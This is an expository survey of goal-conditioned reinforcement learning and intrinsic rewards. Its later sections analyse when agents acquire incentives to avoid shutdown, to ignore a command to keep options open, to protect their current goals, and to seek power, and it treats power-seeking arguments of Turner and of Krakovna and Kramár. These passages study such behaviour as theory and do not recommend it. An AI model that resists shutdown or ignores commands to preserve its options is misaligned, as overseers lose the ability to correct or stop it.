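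As with counterfactual experiences for reward machines, the new label is valid because the environment responds to an action the same way whatever the target. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two further assumptions of the method: the agent either meets a target or doesn't, and a known function maps each state to the target it achieves. The second assumption rules out tasks that depend on history, such as the coffee request, unless the state records the relevant history.

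In the bit game, relabelling raised the longest row that the agent could handle from 13 bits to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a given point. The learning algorithm almost completely solved all three tasks with relabelling and solved none without it. Agents rewarded based on the distance to the target failed, and some learned not to touch the box at all. On a physical arm, the lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in all 5 after the researchers retrained it with noise in the observations.

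### Predicting future visits

Contrastive methods need no reward signal. They estimate how much of its future the agent will spend at the target, with later steps counting for less:

$$p_\gamma(g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr[s_t = g].$$

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an easy way to sample from this distribution. The program picks a random number of steps, usually small but occasionally large, and looks up where the agent was that many steps later.

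One network turns a state and action into a vector, and another turns a possible target into a vector. Training moves the two vectors closer together if the target came from later in the same run, and further apart if it came from another run. After training, the score for a pair of vectors estimates how likely the agent is to visit the target after this action, relative to how common the target is in the data. How common the target is doesn't depend on the action, so for a fixed target the policy can choose the action with the highest score.

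No programmer writes a reward here, but the method still has a definite objective. Its estimate is exactly the value function for a reward equal to $1-\gamma$ times the probability that the next state is the target.

### What current agents can reach

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with far deeper networks than the usual 2 to 5 layers. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied scores by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks, by more than 20 in long mazes and by more than 50 with simulated humanoid bodies. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its target, so the largest ratios partly reflect how rarely the shallow agents got near it. Depth also changed behaviour. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself at the target, one with 16 layers walked to it, and one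 with 256 learned to vault a wall in its way.

Those agents collected their own experience. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) introduced *OGBench* to test agents that learn only from recordings. The objective is to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. In the largest humanoid maze, which can take 3,000 steps to cross, the best of six methods reached its targets 12% of the time. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised that to 42% with the same recordings.

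Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, reached 93% in that maze with a dataset of a billion steps. The best method of 2024 scored 25% on the same dataset, so most of the gain came from the algorithm. It first learns the values of short stretches of a run, then combines them to get the values of longer stretches. It averaged 64% on the five hardest OGBench tasks, compared with 55% for the best earlier method. On the hardest task, which involves moving eight cubes, it scored 5%, while an earlier method holds the record at 15%.

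Agents still do much worse when the recordings contain only short trips that the agents have to join together. *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) reports that standard methods degrade sharply on the large and giant mazes of this kind, while planners that generate short segments and connect them do better. Wang and colleagues found little evidence that deeper networks help on OGBench.

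The other difficulty is randomness in the environment. One OGBench maze has black holes that send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent that sees recorded runs that got through by luck may treat the black hole as a reliable shortcut. Their method checks where else a route might lead before choosing it. Jeon and Lee's method assumes that nothing in the environment is random.

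### How much "a state" leaves open

In practice, a target usually specifies only some features of the state. Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot arm has to bring an object within a set distance of a point, and the rest of the final state, including the arm's position, doesn't matter. *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the features that define success in several standard tests: the agent's position in a maze, the colours of the buttons in a puzzle, and the position and angle of a T-shaped block.

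Park and colleagues made the training goal in OGBench the complete state, including every joint angle of the humanoid, so that nobody would have to choose the relevant features. But the maze tests check only whether the agent has reached the right place, so the success rates don't show whether it would also try to match the goal's pose.

In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023), the current state and the target are both camera images. This kind of goal is defined over the latest observation, so placing a photograph of the target scene in front of the camera would satisfy it.

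### Arriving, staying and the route

Researchers also mean different things by "reaching" a target. Suppose the robot has to get to the kitchen. Plan A arrives at step 20 and stays there. Plan B arrives at step 10, slides straight through and never returns. With $\gamma=0.99$, four common objectives give these values:

| Objective | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on first arrival, which ends the episode | 0.82 | 0.90 | B |
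| −1 per step until first arrival, which ends the episode | −18.2 | −9.6 | B |
| −1 per step away from the kitchen, with no end | −18.2 | −99.1 | A |
| Discounted share of time in the kitchen | 0.82 | 0.009 | A |

Jeon and Lee use the objective in the top row, and Bae and colleagues measure distance with the objective in the row below. Andrychowicz and colleagues keep discounting past the end of each episode as if the task continued, which suits tasks where a puck has to come to rest on the target. Contrastive methods use the objective in the bottom row.

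The two objectives in the middle use the same reward function but favor opposite plans, because only one of them ends the episode on arrival. *Reinforcement Learning with a Disentangled Universal Value Function for Item Recommendation* (2021) restates Schaul and colleagues' definition, in which each goal has its own discount as well as its own reward. A discount of 0 at the target can therefore end the episode there.

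A robot's goal of staying in the kitchen can be defined over its current state alone. The goal of reaching the kitchen once can be defined that way only because the episode ends when the robot arrives. If the episode continued, the state would also have to record whether the robot had visited the kitchen.

The goal "reach the kitchen without going through the laboratory" depends on the route as well as the end state. Two runs that arrive at the same step and end in the same place score the same under every objective in the table, even if one went through the laboratory. The designer would have to include the route in the state, as a reward machine does, or penalise entering the laboratory.

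### Which targets does training draw?

Turner and colleagues weighted all shuffled goals equally, but in goal-conditioned training the weights come from the distribution the program uses to draw its targets. Bae and colleagues describe a common recipe for learning from recordings, in which each target is the current state, a later state from the same run or a random state from the whole dataset.

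Suppose the robot stands in a lobby with two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to a storeroom with no other exit. The right door leads to four connected offices, so it keeps more options open. The share of targets for which the right door is best depends on where the targets come from:

| Source of the targets | Right door is best for |
|---|---|
| Each of the five rooms with equal probability | 80% |
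| Final rooms of past runs that chose a door at random | 50% |
| Final rooms of past runs that went left nine times in ten | 10% |
| One office, every time | 100% |

Only the top row matches the counting argument. With relabelling, targets are states the agent has already reached, so states it rarely enters are rarely targets, however many of them there are. A large wing of offices that the agent never visits adds nothing to the share. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) trains on a single target, directing all of the agent's exploration at one difficult goal.

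The distribution of training targets affects how often the agent practises reaching each target, and so how well it learns to reach it, but not which door is best for a given target. After training, people choose the targets. If nobody ever sends the robot to the storeroom, the right-hand door is best on every trip, whatever the training distribution was.

In this setting, the agent also knows its target before it chooses a door. If it goes right, it does so because its target is there, not because it values the extra rooms. So the fact that most possible targets are on the right doesn't by itself give any single agent a reason to want options. If the agent had to choose a door before learning which of the five equally likely rooms was its target, it would go right because that keeps more rooms within reach.

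### What ending the episode does to persistence

An agent could acquire such a reason if one episode contained several commands. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each target it reaches and expects three commands. The first is to go to the storeroom, and the other two will name rooms drawn at random from all five. If it obeys the first command, it earns 1 and then has a 1/5 chance of already being in the right room for each later command, for an expected total of 1.4. If it ignores the first command and goes right, it can meet each later command with probability 4/5, for an expected total of 1.6. It therefore does not enter the storeroom. If the episode instead ends when the robot first reaches a target, obeying earns 1 and ignoring the command earns 0, so it obeys.

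If the episode ends on arrival, the agent also has no reason to care what happens afterwards, since switching off the robot in the kitchen or sending it elsewhere doesn't affect its return. An agent rewarded for staying at the target has a reason to prevent anyone from moving it, but not necessarily to prevent shutdown, because a goal that is only about the robot's position is still met if the robot is switched off in the kitchen.

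Before arrival, the incentive to avoid shutdown depends on details that designers often choose for convenience. Suppose the kitchen is 20 steps away, and someone is about to switch the robot off at step 3, which ends the episode. With a reward of 1 on arrival, carrying on is worth 0.82 and shutdown is worth 0, so the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown. With −1 per step until the episode ends, carrying on is worth −18.2 and shutdown −3.0, so the robot has a reason to prefer shutdown. If the program keeps giving −1 per step after shutdown, the robot again has a reason to avoid it. The target and the map are the same in all three cases, so counting the states reachable after each choice would not reveal the difference.

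### What an agent must know to meet many goals

An agent that can meet enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for goals that go well beyond reaching one state. The basic goal is a set of state-action pairs that the agent must produce now, on the next step or eventually. A longer goal can require up to $n$ of these in order, where $n$ is the goal's *depth*, and can offer a choice of several such sequences. All these goals are formulas of linear temporal logic, and most depend on history.

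The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth at most $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can observe which actions it chooses for different goals can estimate every transition probability $P$ of the environment with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a coffee machine produces a cup 70% of the time when a robot presses its button. A researcher gives the robot the goal of either pressing a red key now and getting at most $r$ cups from the next ten tries, or pressing a blue key now and getting more than $r$. At $r=6$, the chance of getting at most $r$ cups is 0.35, so a perfect agent presses blue. At $r=7$ the chance is 0.62, so it presses red. From this switch alone, the researcher can infer that the machine works between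 about 65% and 74% of the time, and more tries would narrow the range.

The bound tightens with depth even for unreliable agents. For $P=0.7$, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,000 still reveals the probability to within 0.07. The bound is less informative for rare events. If $P=0.001$, $n=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error can be almost five times the probability itself, so an agent can be quite capable without having learned that the event ever happens.

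Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

They also prove that agents that only need to produce the right state on the next step may contain no information about the probabilities. The theorem also gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, which include "eventually reach this state". This makes sense, because the theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so an agent that wanders at random eventually reaches every state with probability 1, without knowing anything about the environment. An agent needs to know its way around only if it has to arrive quickly, as in OGBench.

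The original proof covers only agents that see the full state and choose their actions without randomness. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions, though agents that use randomness must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle only goals that join two sequences with "or". In all these results, a world model can be reconstructed from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues point out that this does not settle whether the agent uses that information to plan.

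The assumption that every state is reachable from every other also excludes permanent shutdown, because a robot that is never switched on again can't get back to the lobby, just as the robot in the locked storeroom can't. The original theorem therefore doesn't imply that a capable agent has learned how likely its actions are to get it switched off for good.

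## Are rewards for novelty, curiosity and control defined over states?

A goal-conditioned agent needs somebody to choose its targets. Other training methods specify no task and instead reward an agent for reaching something new, meeting something it failed to predict, or being able to affect what happens next. Researchers call these rewards *intrinsic* and the task reward *extrinsic*. Designers mostly use intrinsic rewards to help an agent explore when the task reward comes too rarely to learn from, as in the bit-flipping game. The training program adds an intrinsic bonus $i_t$ to the task reward $e_t$ and trains the agent on the sum.

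Rewards for control depend only on the current state, while most novelty bonuses depend on much more of the past than the coffee reward does.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a state before:

$$i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s_t)}},$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$ so far, including this one. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

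The count accumulates across all training episodes. Suppose the coffee robot walks through the same five rooms in every episode. The first episode earns a bonus of 5 and the hundredth earns 0.5, though the robot saw and did the same things in both. The formal definition of a non-Markovian reward doesn't cover this, because it lets the reward depend only on the current episode so far. Adding every count to the state would make the bonus Markovian, but the counts grow without limit, so no finite reward machine could store them.

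In a video game, almost every screen is new in some detail, so plain counts are of little use. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces them with *pseudo-counts*, which are calculated from a model that estimates how common each observation is. Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 4/20, and 5/21 after seeing it once more. A screen that appeared 4 times in 20 and then 5 times in 21 would have the same frequencies, so the pseudo-count is 4 and the bonus is 0.5. The bonus now also depends on which screens the model treats as similar, so a screen the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero.

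### Rewarding failed predictions

A curiosity reward pays the agent for being wrong about what happens next. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used

$$i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2.$$

Here $\phi$ is a network that turns a screen into a vector, $\hat\phi$ is another network's forecast of that vector from the previous screen and the action, and $\eta$ sets the scale. This would be an ordinary reward on transitions if the networks were fixed, but the forecasting network learns from every step the agent takes, so the bonus for a given transition usually shrinks as training goes on. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) also divided each bonus by a running measure of how much recent returns had varied, which makes the bonus depend on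 the past in a second way.

The usual objection is the "noisy TV" problem. Suppose a robot can watch a screen that shows the result of a fair coin toss at every step. Even a perfect forecaster is wrong half the time, so the robot keeps getting reward for watching the screen, whereas a new room stops giving reward once the forecaster has learned it. To address this, Pathak and colleagues trained $\phi$ to predict which action led from one observation to the next. Leaves moving in the wind reveal nothing about the agent's action, so $\phi$ doesn't need to represent them to make this prediction. When they replaced 40% of the agent's view in a 3D maze with random noise, their agent still solved the task, while one that forecast raw pixels struggled.

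This doesn't help if the agent produces the noise itself. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent a button that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the exit consistently.

*Random network distillation* avoids the problem by changing what the agent has to predict. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the bonus is

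$$i_t = \big\|\hat f(x_{t+1};\theta) - f(x_{t+1})\big\|^2,$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the new observation and $f$ is a network with random parameters that never change. The predictor $\hat f$ learns to copy $f$ on the observations the agent has collected, so its error is large only on unfamiliar ones. A noisy screen no longer makes the answer unpredictable, because $f$ always gives the same output for the same input. At any moment, the bonus is a function of the latest observation alone. Over the course of training it also depends on $\theta$, and so on everything the agent has seen.

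Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game full of traps, shows the difference. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent with random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Agent with no bonus | 2,497 |
| Agent rewarded for errors about the next screen | 400 |

The last agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it through the door. This randomness had the same effect as a noisy TV, although the game didn't seem to contain one. Random network distillation didn't help in every game. On Pitfall!, for example, no agent earned a positive score.

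### Surviving out of curiosity

Burda and colleagues trained curiosity-driven agents on 48 Atari games without the score. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because an agent whose only reward is 1 for every step it stays alive does well at some games. Death was then an ordinary transition back to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid it, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well. The best version outscored a random player in 75% of the games.

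Pathak and colleagues saw the same in Super Mario Bros., where an agent rewarded only for curiosity learned to kill or dodge enemies. Dying restarted the game and returned the agent to a familiar place, where it earned little curiosity reward. If each death had led to a new level, the reward would have favoured dying. The behaviour looks like instrumental convergence, since nobody rewarded survival, but the reason for it is narrower than the one in the counting argument, because death didn't remove any options.

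Novelty bonuses can also reward dangerous behaviour. Once agents trained with random network distillation had collected all the points they reliably could, they often began to jump back and forth over a moving skull or step between laser beams. Burda and colleagues suggest that agents keep earning a bonus for this because such moments are hard to survive and therefore rare in their experience.

As with goal-conditioned agents, it also matters how the program treats the end of a game. If it stops counting bonuses there, an agent that tries a risky jump towards a secret room could lose all its future novelty bonuses, which can make it too cautious. Agents whose bonuses carried on across games explored more rooms.

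### Novelty within one episode

Some bonuses start afresh in every episode. One of them, E3B, pays

$$b_t = \phi(o_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\,\phi(o_t), \qquad C_t = \sum_{i\le t}\phi(o_i)\phi(o_i)^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $C$ summarises the observations of the current episode. If $\phi$ only marks which square of a grid the agent is on and $\lambda$ is 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third, and returns to 1 in the next episode. This is a non-Markovian reward in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the observation history of the run. Another, NovelD, pays for moving from a familiar observation to a less familiar one, as measured by random network distillation, but only the first time in each episode. It therefore depends on both the episode and the whole of training.

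An agent can't avoid repeating itself if it can't remember what it has done. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested how much an agent's memory affects what it gains from such bonuses. They combined the two bonuses with five kinds of memory network and a memoryless control, and trained ten copies of each combination.

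In one task, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid, and stepping off it sends the agent back to the start. In another, the agent has to see an object and later choose the matching side of a junction, where guessing succeeds half the time. The table shows success rates without a bonus and with E3B.

| Memory | Path, no bonus | Path, E3B | Junction, no bonus | Junction, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
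| LSTM | 14% | 17% | 50% | 98% |
| GRU | 14% | 18% | 50% | 92% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% | 86% | 76% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 49% | 91% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 76% | 97% |
| None | 6% | 0% | 35% | 50% |

On the path task, the bonus made every agent try more squares, but only agents that could remember a long path benefited much. On the junction task, the agent had to remember only one fact, and the bonus mainly determined whether it went to look at the object. On a third task, where the agent had to repeat a sequence of symbols in reverse, the bonus made almost no difference, because the agent saw the same symbols whatever it did.

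The path task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the visible goal, so a reward machine with a single state can produce that reward. As in the tiger problem, the agent still needs memory to earn it reliably.

Malegaonkar and colleagues also penalized the agent 1/128 for each step off the path. This didn't change the best policy, because an agent that knows the path never incurs the penalty. Yet without a bonus, every agent's success rate fell to 0%, because the agents learned to stay on squares they knew were safe. With either bonus, the best two agents recovered to between 55% and 59%, even though NovelD's bonus was only about 0.3 times the penalty. In another version, the agent received a reward of 0.1 for each step forward along the path, and adding E3B made most agents worse. RetNet's success rate, for example, fell from 75% to 61%. Neither bonus has the form of reward shaping that leaves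 the best policy unchanged, so either could have changed which policy was best. The study used small grid tasks and a single learning algorithm, and it measured the agents' behavior but not the contents of their memories.

### Spreading visits evenly

*Maximum-entropy exploration* rewards an agent for spreading its time evenly over the states. If $d(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$, the agent maximises the entropy

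$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\log_2 d(s),$$

which is highest when all the shares are equal. It matters whether $d$ describes one run or the average over many.

Suppose the coffee robot starts in the left or the right room with equal probability, steps into the corridor, and then enters one of the rooms. If it tosses a coin in the corridor to choose the room, then over many runs it spends a third of its time in each place, and the entropy of its average visits is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. If it instead remembers where it started and goes to the other room, the average visits and the entropy are the same. More generally, for any policy with memory, there is a memoryless one with the same average visits, an older result that *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) uses.

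In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) instead seek the highest entropy within each run, averaged over runs. The robot with a memory visits all three places every time and scores 1.58. Without a memory, it returns to the room it came from in half of its runs, which score only 0.92. Its average is therefore 1.25, and no other memoryless rule does better.

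Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for single runs, and that memoryless policies generally do worse. But finding the optimal policy is NP-hard. They compared the two kinds of policy in two three-state worlds, over runs of 9 and 10 steps. Remembering the last two states was enough to perform optimally in one world, but in the other, policies that remembered less than the whole run did worse.

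The entropy of the states visited in a single run is a goal over state histories, and a history-dependent reward given at the end of the run can express it. The entropy of the state distribution averaged over runs is not a goal over histories. Suppose the robot picks a room at the start and stays there. "Always left" and "always right" each have an entropy of 0, and tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an entropy of 1 bit. Under any reward, even one that depends on the whole history, the expected return of the coin toss is the average of the other two policies' returns, so it can't be higher than both. Preferring the coin toss to both policies therefore violates Bowling and colleagues' independence condition.

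In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) treat this as one of a class of problems where the goal is to minimise a convex function $f(d)$ of the visits. In a convex function, mixing two options never scores higher than the average of their scores. Examples include negative entropy and the distance between an agent's visits and an expert's. They prove that some of these goals cannot be expressed as a fixed Markovian reward, but that an ordinary learner can still solve them if the reward keeps changing.

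The method is a game between a learner and a program that sets its reward. In each round, the program computes $\bar d(s)$, the average share of time that the learner's policies so far have spent in state $s$. To maximize entropy, it can set the reward to $-\log_2 \bar d(s)$. If the robot has spent three quarters of its time on the left, the reward is 0.42 in the left room and 2 in the right room, so the learner goes right. Over many rounds, the average of the policies approaches the optimum, though no single policy needs to. The reward in each round is Markovian and, like a count bonus, is higher in places the agent has rarely visited.

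### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed rewarding an agent for how much it could affect its own future. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later observes. For a state $s$ and the next $n$ actions,

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} \big[\,H(S_{t+n}) - H(S_{t+n}\mid a_1,\ldots,a_n)\,\big].$$

The first term measures how uncertain the state after $n$ steps is, and the second measures how uncertain it remains once the actions are known. In a deterministic world, the actions determine the final state, so the second term is 0. The first term is largest when the agent is equally likely to end in each state it can reach, so an agent that can reach $N$ states has an empowerment of $\log_2 N$.

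In the earlier example of a locked storeroom and four connected offices, a robot in the offices has an empowerment of 2 bits if it has enough steps to end in any of the four. Its empowerment is 0 bits if it is in the storeroom or switched off.

The maximum in the formula matters when many actions have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes a state with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. An agent that picks actions evenly almost always gets the common result, so the same quantity without the maximum is only about 0.08 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the agent could choose between two results. Empowerment is modal in Skalse and Abate's terms because it depends on what the agent could do, whatever it actually does. A robot that stands still in the offices therefore keeps its 2 bits.

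Unlike the novelty bonuses, empowerment depends on the current state and how the world works, not on the past. A robot earns the same 2 bits on its hundredth visit to the offices as on its first. Empowerment also depends on what counts as the future state. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that a calculation using only location sensors measures only the agent's influence over where it will be. In the stop/go example, the screen is dark after "stop", so empowerment is 0 bits if the sensor is the screen, but 2 bits if the sensor records both button presses. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses whole trajectories instead of final states, which gives the logarithm of the number of trajectories an observer could tell apart. After "go", the last screen gives 1 bit and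 the full sequence of screens gives 2.

Turner and colleagues derive the value of open options by averaging over many reward functions. An agent that maximises empowerment values open options for their own sake, so we can explain why it would avoid shutdown without considering what other goals would favour. For the same reason, its behaviour is not evidence about agents with other goals.

Keeping options open is also different from learning about the world. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring one day or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off a display. Otherwise the display stays on and responds to the agent's buttons. Controlling the display gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment at every other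 step, and a dark display gives none, so an agent that maximises empowerment never inspects the machine. Rewards for surprising observations lead to the same choice, because the display also shows random colours. Count bonuses over 64 steps or more do too.

### What remains when the bonus fades

Novelty fades with practice, unlike empowerment. In the alarm example, the long-run average of the count bonus is 0 for every policy, so the bonus eventually gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another. Any lasting effect of the bonus must be in the agent's policy.

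That policy usually doesn't have access to the training program's count of visits to each state. It can learn behaviour that used to lead to new things, such as walking down corridors. If it has a memory, it can also learn to go where it hasn't yet been in the current episode.

Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward, then tested it on two other levels. The table shows the average distance it covered.

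| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only, then no more learning | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1, then more curiosity training on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| The same amount of curiosity training on the new level only | 400 | 12 |

The agent did well on level 3 without any further bonus, so it had kept a useful skill. It did badly on level 2 at first, probably because that level looks much darker, but adapted quickly. More curiosity training on level 3 gradually made its policy worse. The agent reached an obstacle it couldn't pass and had already learned to predict everything up to that point, so it received almost no bonus. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. In a 3D maze, an agent trained first on curiosity alone later learned a rewarded task on a new map faster than one that started from scratch.

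These results show that skills can remain after the bonus is gone. They don't show whether the agent had learned to seek new places or just to run to the right and jump, since either would get it through level 3.

A language-model agent gives better evidence of a general tendency to explore. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave a step a reward of 1 if it made a web application run code that had not yet run in that session, and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only the pages, so the reward depends on a record inside the software that is hidden from it. A general-purpose language model explored 86 applications, and the researchers cut each episode after its last rewarded step. They then trained a smaller model, whose memory compresses each past step into a single vector, to copy the remaining 24,000 steps.

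On 10 applications it had never seen, the agent reached new code in an average of 20.7 out of 50 steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which received its full history, averaged 19.9 with text alone and 20.9 with screenshots. Two other open agents averaged 8.4 and 5.9. The trained agent read about 2,100 tokens (pieces of text) per step, while Gemini with screenshots read about 46,500.

The agent received no rewards or updates during these tests, so it had already learned to look for parts of an application it had not yet tried, using its memory of the session. Its behaviour was organised around a history of observations and actions. But it learned by copying a model that was already exploring, and the reward only selected which steps it copied, so the tendency could have come from that model or from the reward's selection of steps.

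## Does training give an agent a goal over states?

The web-testing agent kept looking for untried parts of an application after its novelty reward had stopped, so training had given it a tendency that no longer depended on that reward. Whether the counting arguments apply to trained agents depends on what such tendencies are defined over.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes an agent but usually doesn't become the agent's goal. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely in similar situations if a high reward followed it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the parts of the network that led the robot to the bin, such as those that recognise rubbish and move the arm. If nothing in the network represents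 the button yet, a press can't strengthen an interest in the button.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that training selects for whatever goes along with reward as much as for reward itself, whereas many people expect selection for high reward to produce reward optimisers. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a target, and the target is the only red object around, training equally favours reaching the target, reaching red things and earning reward. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms end up maximising reward, but only if the agent tries every action in every state, including actions that would destroy it.

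An agent might also find out about the button. Turner expects a capable rubbish-collecting robot to leave it alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and the robot would then leave rubbish on the floor. Avoiding the button would protect the robot's current goal, and protecting one's goal is a convergent subgoal. This step assumes that the robot's goal concerns where the rubbish ends up. A robot that has only learned to pick up rubbish when it sees some has no reason to influence its own future behaviour.

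The argument is weakest for agents that plan. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. MuZero, for example, searches for moves with high predicted reward, so its search pursues something close to reward. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods without a world model. Language models are also a difficult case because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner wrote in 2022 that the essay had not analysed this.

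*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a goal as a target state that the agent steers towards from a goal as a measure of success. Reward is a measure of success that the training algorithm uses to change the agent. After training, the agent steers towards its target, which may differ from what the reward measured. Calling the target a state assumes that the goal is defined over states, but an agent could also steer by a rule about the past.

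### Every goal that fits the training data

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, model training as narrowing down an agent's goal without fully determining it. The agent acts in a finite MDP, and its goal is a vector $\theta$ that gives each state $s$ a reward $r^\theta(s)$. The agent visits only some states during training. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every vector under which the trained agent's action is the best one in each of those states. In CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, this set includes both vectors that reward reaching the coin and vectors that reward reaching the end.

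The agent then arrives in a state it has never seen. One action leads for certain to a terminal state, shutdown, where the agent collects that state's reward once. The other actions lead to more unfamiliar states. Some of these are *recurrent*, which means that the agent can follow a policy that always brings it back. Krakovna and Kramár measure how much a recurrent state can pay by its expected discounted number of visits,

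$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,\mathbf{1}[s_t = s_{rec}]\Big],$$

which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If a robot first reaches a charger on step 5 and can return to it every 10 steps, $V$ is 0.46 at $\gamma=0.8$, just above 1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 10 at $\gamma=0.99$.

Suppose that $\theta$ makes shutdown the best choice. Shutdown must then be worth at least as much as returning to the charger again and again, so if $V>1$ and the charger's reward is positive,

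$$r^\theta(\text{shutdown}) \;\ge\; V\, r^\theta(\text{charger}) \;>\; r^\theta(\text{charger}).$$

Swapping the two rewards makes returning to the charger worth $V\,r^\theta(\text{shutdown})$, while shutdown is now worth the charger's old reward, which is less. For example, let $V=10$, with original rewards of 20 for shutdown and 1 for the charger. Before the swap, shutdown is worth 20 and returning to the charger is worth 10, so the robot shuts down. After the swap, shutdown is worth 1 and returning to the charger is worth 200, so the robot returns to the charger.

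The swap changes rewards only in states the agent never saw, so the new vector fits the training data as well as the old one. Each recurrent state with $V>1$ gives a different swap. If there are $n$ of them, every vector that favours shutdown has $n$ partners that avoid it, and no two vectors share a partner. At least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the compatible goals therefore avoid shutdown, which is half for one recurrent state, 80% for four and 99% for ninety-nine. Raising the discount factor brings more recurrent states above the threshold. The proof applies the retargetability theorem to a set of goals that training has already trimmed.

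Krakovna and Kramár list their assumptions openly:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get back from the new state to any state it saw in training.

Some of these assumptions matter more than they seem to. If the agent loses 1 point per step in every state, as in some of the goal-reaching tasks above, shutdown looks attractive because it ends the losses. Thorstad uses the albino snake to challenge the assumption of random choice from the set. The swap also requires that the agent has never encountered shutdown. If designers had trained it to stop on request, the reward for shutdown would have helped explain its training behaviour, and changing that reward could make the explanation no longer fit.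 Thorstad supports including such requests in training.

The fit also depends on whether the agent could reach the new state from the training states. The sixth assumption rules out only a path from the new state back to the training states. If the robot could have walked from its training office to the charger, a reward of 20 there might make its trained behaviour suboptimal. The swapped vector would then no longer be in the set, unless "best" means best among the outcomes the agent met in training.

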